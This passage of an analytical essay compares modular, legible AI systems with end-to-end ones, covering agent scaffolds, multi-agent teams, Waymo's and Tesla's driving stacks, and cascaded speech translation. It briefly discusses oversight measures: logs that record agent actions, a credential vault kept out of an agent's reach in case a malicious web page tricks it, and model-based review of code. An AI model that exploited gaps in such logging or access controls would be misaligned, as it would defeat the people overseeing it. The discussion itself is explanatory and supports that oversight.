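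OpenAI had explained why these features matter two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. The model also produced roughly a sixth as much text.

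The harness that adds a channel ARC Prize can't see scores far higher than the one that passes information only through readable notes. That channel is unreadable mainly because of company policy. OpenAI describes the private reasoning as messages that the model writes before it acts, and it chooses not to show them to outsiders. The comparison therefore measures the value of a fuller memory. It is weaker evidence against readable representations than it first appears, because it doesn't show that the memory has to be illegible.

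The scores without reasoning support this interpretation. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points, so compaction or some other difference in how the harnesses handle history must have mattered a great deal. A score with only one of the two features switched on would help settle the question, but neither organisation published one.

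Astra's visible notes were also terse. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is the colour of a mechanism. Someone watching the game could decode this, but it would mean nothing on its own. A third harness let Astra run code, and Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. A person can read these programs, and nobody had to design them in advance.

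Comparisons between models go wrong when people ignore the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. Strands Agents, which makes an agent toolkit, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent in the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. Nobody appears to have checked that claim independently.

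### Simple and elaborate scaffolds with the same model

METR tested whether commercial coding scaffolds outperform the simpler ones it uses for its own evaluations. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) compared four designs:

- ReAct takes an action, looks at the result and repeats.
- Triframe has one copy of the model advise on strategy, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. It then carries out the action with the highest rating.
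- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a simple loop with longer instructions and a better tool for editing files.
- Claude Code is also a loop, but it can start further agents to search or plan.

METR compared Claude Code with ReAct using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe using GPT-5. It then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. METR considered neither difference statistically significant.

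The commercial scaffolds may have been at a disadvantage because companies design them for users who check in on the work, while METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. METR also worried that Claude Code needed a larger token budget, but raising it from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

Some programmers have reached similar conclusions from their own work. Zmiev (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, lists the coding workflows that he thinks each new model has made unnecessary, and says people keep using them for months afterwards. He cites a benchmark on which mini-swe-agent, a nearly bare scaffold, matched or beat Claude Code and Codex. He also cites a test of 26 sets of instructions for how agents should test their code, in which giving no instructions did well above average.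 Zmiev limits his argument to the strongest models and accepts that small ones still need much of this help.

Addy Osmani draws the opposite lesson from his experience as a software engineer. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, he writes that a decent model in a great harness beats a great model in a bad one. Both views could be right, since a bad harness can waste a model's ability even if a great harness adds little to a plain, competent one.

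*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for Osmani's side. GAIA is a set of questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. Jason Starace, an independent researcher, tested five models in three scaffolds and registered his predictions in advance. The scaffolds were ReAct, one that wrote a plan and then carried it out, and one with a planner, an actor and a rater. The table shows the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold, leaving out runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's service.

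| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the three Claude models, this held for the easier questions but not the harder ones. Opus answered 56 per cent of the harder questions correctly with ReAct and 84 per cent with the planner, actor and rater.

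Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the effect. ReAct had different tools from the other scaffolds, including a web browser in place of a search tool. For Opus, the two scaffolds with identical tools performed almost equally well, so the tools may explain part of the 28 points. Starace also turned off reasoning in every model to save money. A written plan may help a model more when it can't reason before acting, so the scaffold may have been making up for the missing reasoning.

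### Several agents or one

Dividing work among agents is a modular decomposition, and the messages between them are usually readable. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when it helps. The researchers, from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

1. Independent agents work separately, and the program joins their outputs together.
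2. Centralised agents report to an orchestrator, which assigns the work and checks it.
3. Decentralised agents debate with one another.
4. Hybrid teams have an orchestrator and also some direct messages between agents.

They ran 260 combinations of model, team and task, giving teams and single agents the same tools and roughly equal computation. On financial analysis, a centralised team raised the average score by about 81 per cent, from 0.349 to 0.631. Its agents could investigate company filings, news and other sources in parallel. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. A team of independent agents scored 0.170, compared with 0.568 for the single agent.

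In the Minecraft task, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both were immediately available. The team then spent much of its limited budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent solved more than about 45 per cent of a task set. If that holds, better models will make many hand-designed teams counterproductive, as Sutton's account would suggest. However, the statistical model behind this threshold explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance, and newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

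Checks between agents seemed to help. One measure of error amplification, which estimates the extra work that coordination failures caused, was 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for centralised ones. But the teams' failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, had expected people to spend years learning how to organise agents. In October 2026 he wrote in One Useful Thing that he had been wrong and had made the mistake the bitter lesson warns against. His main example is OpenAI's announcement in September that thousands of agents had proved a famous conjecture about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI set the goals, put the agents into groups and redirected them once, while Codex passed the best ideas between groups. The agents organised the rest themselves and sent about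 2.7 million messages in 88 hours.

Mollick is well informed, but this is an observer's account, and nobody ran a carefully designed organisation of agents on the same problem for comparison. In his own test, Codex used 3 agents to find ideas for an article when he let it decide how to organise the work, and 13 when he sketched three teams. He doesn't report which arrangement produced better ideas. He also says he doesn't know how well such agents would handle the long, routine work that makes up most of what organisations do.

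The swarm also shows that a system can be illegible even when its messages are readable. A person reading one message every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 940 days to read 2.7 million of them. A hand-designed organisation with a few fixed handovers would have been much easier to follow, whether or not it could have found the proof.

### What Anthropic removed

An early version of Anthropic's scaffold for long coding jobs used context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, tended to finish hastily when its context window was nearly full. Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, didn't do this, and the company's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

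In March 2026 Anthropic described a later scaffold in more detail. It had three roles. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification. A generator built the program one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. An evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would and sent back a list of faults. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on a written contract defining success. One contract, for the level editor of a game-making program, had 27 criteria.

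The engineer who built the full scaffold compared it with a single agent, using Opus 4.5 in both. The scaffold cost more than 20 times as much. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls, while the scaffold's was playable, although a wall blocked the player's path. The engineer was judging their own scaffold on individual runs, but the difference was clear.

The engineer then tried to simplify the scaffold. A drastically reduced version couldn't match the earlier results, but removing one part at a time worked better. Opus 4.6 came out during this work and could build for more than two hours without sprints, so the engineer removed them. The engineer kept the planner because the generator attempted too little without it. The evaluator was now a waste of money on work the model could do reliably alone, but it still found serious gaps in harder work. In a music program, for example,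 it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

This pattern resembles Starace's results, in which the choice of scaffold hardly affected Opus's performance on easy questions but affected it a lot on hard ones. As models improve, hard tasks can become easy, and developers then give the agent something more difficult. The engineer concluded that the range of useful scaffolds moves as models improve but doesn't shrink.

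Anthropic has also removed over 80 per cent of Claude Code's standing instructions for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests, according to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*. Tariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, said that examples now "tend to constrain" the model. The reported test result shows only that the instructions had stopped helping, not that they constrained the model. Weaker models still get the long version. For *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, Product Compass captured the instructions sent to each model and found 830 words for Opus 4.8, down from 2,686, but 2,094 for Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5.

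### Which parts disappear

Most of the parts that Anthropic removed had compensated for a weakness in the model. Developers have been more inclined to keep parts that record what an agent does, check its work or limit what it can access.

| Part | Main purpose | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Compensate for rushing near the end of the window | Dropped them with Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints | Compensate for losing track of long jobs | Dropped them with Opus 4.6 |
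| Detailed instructions and examples | Compensate for poor judgement | Cut them by over 80 per cent for its strongest models |
| Planner | Compensate for attempting too little | Kept it with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluator | Check the work | Kept it for harder tasks |
| Session log | Record every event | Designed it to outlast any one scaffold |
| Password vault | Limit access | Put it out of the agent's reach |

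The session log and the vault are parts of Managed Agents, a service Anthropic designed on the assumption that scaffolds will keep changing. The log stores every event in order outside the model's context window, so neither a summary nor a crash can erase it. The vault keeps passwords and access keys outside the environment where the model's code runs, so the model can't find them there even if a malicious web page tricks it into looking.

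Limits of this kind matter more as models become more capable. Anthropic considered giving agents keys with narrow permissions, but that would have relied on a guess about how little a model could do with such a key, and the guess could prove wrong as models improve. Similarly, someone who needs to know what an agent did needs a log, however capable the agent is.

Some components both compensate for a model's limitations and serve other purposes. The evaluator checks the generator's work, but it also compensates for a model's tendency to praise its own output, so it becomes less useful as the generator makes fewer mistakes. Anthropic recommends subagents, which have their own context windows, both to save space in the main window and to enforce restrictions. A larger window would remove the first reason but not the second.

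People are also handing some of the checking to models. According to notes by the programmer Simon Willison, the Claude Code team still reviews critical changes by hand but relies increasingly on automated review for the outer layers of the product. In those layers, the remaining check is done by another model and is only as trustworthy as that model.

Removing a part that compensates for a model's weakness can make a system less legible, even if nobody added the part to make the system legible. Context resets needed a structured handover note, and sprints produced contracts and test results for each feature. Without resets and sprints, a manager has the specification, a final report and a very long log. Developers can still require the shorter documents, but legibility would then be the only reason for the added expense, since the model no longer needs the documents to do the work.

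The bank in the loan example could make its agent list the records it used and get a loan officer's approval before refusing anyone. Neither rule specifies how to judge an application, so the bank would have no reason to drop them if it switched to a better model. The officer would know which records the agent had used and could overrule it, but would not know how much each record had affected its decision.

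## Modular and end-to-end systems in driving and spoken language

Modular and end-to-end systems are both in use in self-driving cars and spoken language. Most of the older contests were between a learned system and a pipeline full of hand-written parts. In these two fields, both kinds of system rely heavily on learning, and they differ mainly in whether they keep readable results between the parts.

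### The classic driving stack

The classic self-driving program has four modules. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a car comes up behind a cyclist on a street with a parked van.

| Module | Task | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Find the objects in the sensor data | Cyclist 20 metres ahead, moving at 5 metres a second; parked van 35 metres ahead |
| Prediction | Estimate what each object will do | The cyclist will probably move left within three seconds to pass the van |
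| Planning | Choose a path and speed | Slow to 5 metres a second and stay behind the cyclist |
| Control | Follow the path | Commands to the brakes and steering |

In a modular driving system, an engineer can read the list of detected objects, their predicted movements and the planned path. If the car hits a cyclist, the engineer can tell from the logs whether the perception module failed to detect the cyclist, the prediction module got the cyclist's movement wrong, or the planning module produced a bad path.

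The drawback is that each module receives only what the previous one passes on. In early systems, programmers decided what to record about each object. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the record for a vehicle might contain its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. A cyclist who glances over one shoulder is probably about to move out, but the prediction module can't use that clue if the record has no field for head movements. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, told the publication that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

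### Tesla, Wayve and Waymo

Tesla gave up the modular design a few years ago. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company had liked explicit modules because they were much easier to debug, but had found it very hard to write human values into code. Tesla replaced the modules with an end-to-end network that works from camera images. The British company Wayve also trains a single transformer for the whole driving task and argues that such a network adapts more easily to new cities. *Understanding AI* reports that both companies expect to win because of the bitter lesson.

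Waymo tried something similar. Its research model EMMA, built on Google's Gemini, turned camera images directly into a planned path. EMMA handled complicated scenes well, but it needed too much computation and judged distances poorly. The system that the company describes in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) has three large learned parts:

- A sensor fusion encoder combines cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. It works quickly and locates objects precisely.
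- A vision-language model trained using Gemini interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane.
- A decoder takes the results from both, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path.

The model's three parts pass each other embeddings, learned lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. During training, error signals flow back through all three. The model also describes objects, their attributes and the road layout in a form that engineers and other programs can check. A separate validation layer examines each proposed path before the car follows it.

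Waymo's system is both modular and trained end to end. Dragomir Anguelov, who leads its research, said in an interview that "you can still have modules and train things end-to-end", and that there is no agreement yet on whether to use just one component. Waymo and Wayve may also differ less than their marketing suggests. Waymo's EMMA model detected objects and mapped roads as well as planning paths, and Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", although the company has published little about what it does.

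Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) agrees with Sutton about hand-designed structure. It says that the company's many small modules became impossible to maintain, and that larger models learn what matters from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors". But Waymo rejects a single black box. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo published no measurements with this claim, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour the company, given its long head start.

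### Safety records

The best independent evidence concerns Waymo. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Federal rules then required companies to report even trivial contact, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports the resulting count as 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between July 2021 and December 2024, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas and years. The study is a preprint, and its counts depend on the researchers' judgement.

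Waymo's own staff reached a similar conclusion in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles of driving. The main results listed in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* include 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians.

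Tesla's robotaxis have driven much less. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, Texas, up to mid-January 2026, and put this at about eight times the human rate. That comparison is shaky because Tesla has to report collisions that ordinary drivers might not report to the police. Figures from Teoh and colleagues imply roughly 4 police-reportable crashes per million miles for human drivers. If all 14 Tesla crashes were police-reportable, Tesla's rate would be 17.5 per million miles, more than four times as high. But Teoh and colleagues judged only 22 per cent of the company reports they read to be police-reportable. At that share, Tesla's rate would be about 3.9, roughly the same as the human rate. The true share is probably higher, since regulators stopped requiring reports of many trivial incidents in June 2025, just before Tesla's service began.

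More recent counts provide little evidence. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Tesla's filing for mid-June to mid-July 2026 listed only two incidents, and that in both another driver hit a stationary Tesla. Electrek attributes the low number to how few Tesla robotaxis were running. By its count, Tesla had reported 18 incidents in total and Waymo about 697, but Waymo had some 3,000 cars in service.

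Even with perfect crash data, comparing the two companies would not show which architecture is safer. Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. Tesla also had a safety monitor in every robotaxi during the crashes of July to November 2025, according to Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*, and the monitors may have prevented other crashes. Waymo's results also vary by city, with a crash rate 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent below in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent below in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) cautions that inconsistent reporting may explain some of that spread. Still, given this much variation within one company, a difference between two companies in different places could easily have nothing to do with their networks.

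The insurance institute's data also end a year before Waymo described its current architecture. A proper test would compare driving systems with and without the checkable outputs, using the same sensors on the same streets. Waymo could run much of this test in simulation.

### Cascades and direct speech models

Researchers can run much closer comparisons in spoken language. A voice assistant built as a cascade uses three models in turn. The first transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply, and a third model reads the reply aloud. A direct speech-to-speech model takes in sound and produces sound without needing a transcript in between. A cascade that translates speech into text has only the first two steps.

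The language model receives only the transcript, which is easy to check but leaves out tone of voice. "Fine" spoken cheerfully and "fine" spoken through gritted teeth look the same. The transcript also passes on recognition errors. If the recogniser writes "fifteen" when the speaker said "fifty", the language model can only infer from context that something is wrong.

*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 systems that translate speech into text, across 13 language pairs. Twelve were cascades, and four were speech models, such as Whisper, used without a language model. The other six were speech language models. These still consist of parts, but the speech encoder sends the large language model unreadable vectors instead of a transcript.

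Comparing a speech language model with a cascade built on the same language model therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the readable representation, which the historical contests rarely did. Papi and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen3-Omni, a speech language model from Alibaba, and four cascades that used the related text-only model Qwen3. A program estimated the quality of each translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

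| Test | Qwen3-Omni | Whisper, then Qwen3 | Best of the four cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sentences, from English | 94.4 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
| Read sentences, into English | 93.5 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| Volunteers' recordings, from English | 87.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| Volunteers' recordings, into English | 85.2 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| European Parliament, from English | 91.8 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| European Parliament, into English | 87.4 | 86.2 | 87.9 |
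| YouTube videos, from English | 66.3 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

Qwen3-Omni beat the Whisper cascade on all seven tests and the best of the four cascades on five. But its score was never more than 1.4 points from the best cascade's, and it takes a gap of about 2 points for people to agree with the program's ranking nine times out of ten. Choosing the best cascade separately for each test slightly favors the cascades. However, Alibaba had trained Qwen3-Omni further to connect speech with language, while the cascades combined ready-made parts, so the extra training may account for some of its lead.

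With a good recogniser, using a transcript lowered performance very little on these tests. The choice of recogniser often mattered more. On the YouTube videos, which have background noise, replacing Whisper with Meta's Seamless lowered the cascade's score from 65.0 to 35.8.

### Noise, emotion and delay

Papi and colleagues found that cascades were the most reliable overall among the 22 systems. Human raters gave a leading cascade an average of 81.7 out of 100 on a sample of translations, compared with 80.4 for Voxtral, a speech language model from Mistral. The sample had only 60 items for each of eight language pairs, and Voxtral did better on three of the pairs.

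The cascades handled noise worse than the speech language models did. When other people were talking in the background, the cascades' recognisers often produced words that nobody had said, and the language model, which never received the audio, repeated or built on them. The best speech language models also handled speakers who switched between languages better than the cascades did. On long talks, two of the older speech language models lost more than 90 per cent of their score, while the better cascades and Voxtral lost almost nothing.

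Cascades translated emotional speech more accurately than every speech language model except Qwen3-Omni, even though a transcript discards the speaker's tone. A written translation depends mostly on the words, so losing the tone may do little harm. The test measured only the accuracy of written translations, so it does not show how well a voice assistant could comfort an upset caller from a transcript alone.

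In these tests, model size seemed to affect speed more than the use of a cascade did, although developers often give speed as a reason to avoid cascades, because two or three models have to run in turn. Qwen3-Omni and a cascade with a large language model both took 27 to 34 times as long as the models that used no language model. Voxtral was up to 33 times faster than those two.

A cascade also makes faults easier to locate. When Papi and colleagues tested whether systems translated references to men and women equally well, a cascade of Whisper and Google's Gemma 3 did 26 per cent worse for women. When Gemma was replaced with Tower+, a language model specialised in translation, the cascade did about 4 per cent worse for men. Both cascades used the same recogniser, so the bias must have come mainly from the language model.

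### Whether direct models have caught up

Voice assistants have to reason as well as translate, and early direct models reasoned much worse than text models. In December 2024 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 spoken logic questions. GPT-4o answered 92 per cent correctly when the questions were given as text, but its speech-to-speech version answered 66 per cent correctly. OpenAI reported 82.8 per cent for its next speech-to-speech model, released in August 2025. That closed more than half of the gap with GPT-4o's text score, although text models had also improved by then.

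In translation, the best speech language models had almost caught up with cascades by the end of 2025, but many specialists still preferred cascades. Papi and colleagues report that cascades beat direct systems in the 2024 and 2025 contests run by the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT). *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) describes another cascade, built for the 2026 contest in simultaneous translation, where the system translates while the person is still speaking. Its developers chose that design partly because of the previous year's results and partly because it let them choose each component freely. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) cites two more cascaded entries.

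These choices show what experienced teams expected to work, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. On the related task of judging translation quality, *HydraQE* (2026) reports that a direct model, which uses the original speech, beat systems that worked from a transcript. A recogniser's mistake can make a good translation look wrong, so access to the audio is especially useful for this task. Across spoken language tasks, direct models have matched or overtaken cascades where sound carries information that the transcript loses, while cascades remain competitive where the words are enough.

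### Joint training with readable outputs

Waymo's design avoids choosing between a strict bottleneck and an unreadable network. A common way to train such a system is to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{readable}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the final task, such as driving, and $L_{\text{readable}}$ is the error in the readable output, such as a list of objects. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second error counts. Both errors send signals back through the network, so the parts learn to work together while the system also learns to report what it has found.

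If the planner receives the embedding as well as the object list, the bottleneck formula gives a penalty of zero. But people or programs still have to label the objects, the car needs computation to produce the list, and a large $\lambda$ could make the network use capacity on details that don't affect driving. Waymo gives no measurements of these drawbacks.

A readable output can even make a system more accurate. In 2024 the French laboratory Kyutai built this kind of hybrid with Moshi, a speech-to-speech model that predicts the words of its reply as text just before it produces the matching sound. Kyutai reported that this text almost tripled Moshi's accuracy on spoken questions compared with a version that produced only sound. The text makes it easier for the model to use what it learned from written language, much as written reasoning does. Moshi is small and old by the standards of 2026,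 so larger direct models might gain less from adding text.

The hybrid gives up the assurance that the readable list fully explains what the car does. As with Steerling-8B and written reasoning, part of the information travels through a channel that nobody can read. A car might list the cyclist correctly and still swerve because of something in the embedding that isn't on the list.

Waymo partly makes up for this by giving a separate program the power to reject a path. It says that the validation layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws. A simple check of this kind might calculate the stopping distance

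$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $t$ is its reaction time and $a$ is how hard it can brake. At 12 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 14.4 metres to stop. The layer could then reject any path that takes the car at that speed to within 10 metres of a stationary pedestrian in its way. It can do this without knowing why the network proposed the path, but it does need the pedestrian's position, which is why the structured outputs are useful. By Waymo's account, the driving model also supplies signals for this validation. If so, a pedestrian whom the model fails to detect could be missing from both the plan and the check.

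The planned path is a strict bottleneck, but it barely reduces performance because the controller needs little except where to go and how fast. The old object list reduced performance much more, because later modules needed details that programmers had left out. A transcript falls between the two. It contains most of what a translator needs, but it may leave out what matters most to an assistant answering a distressed caller.
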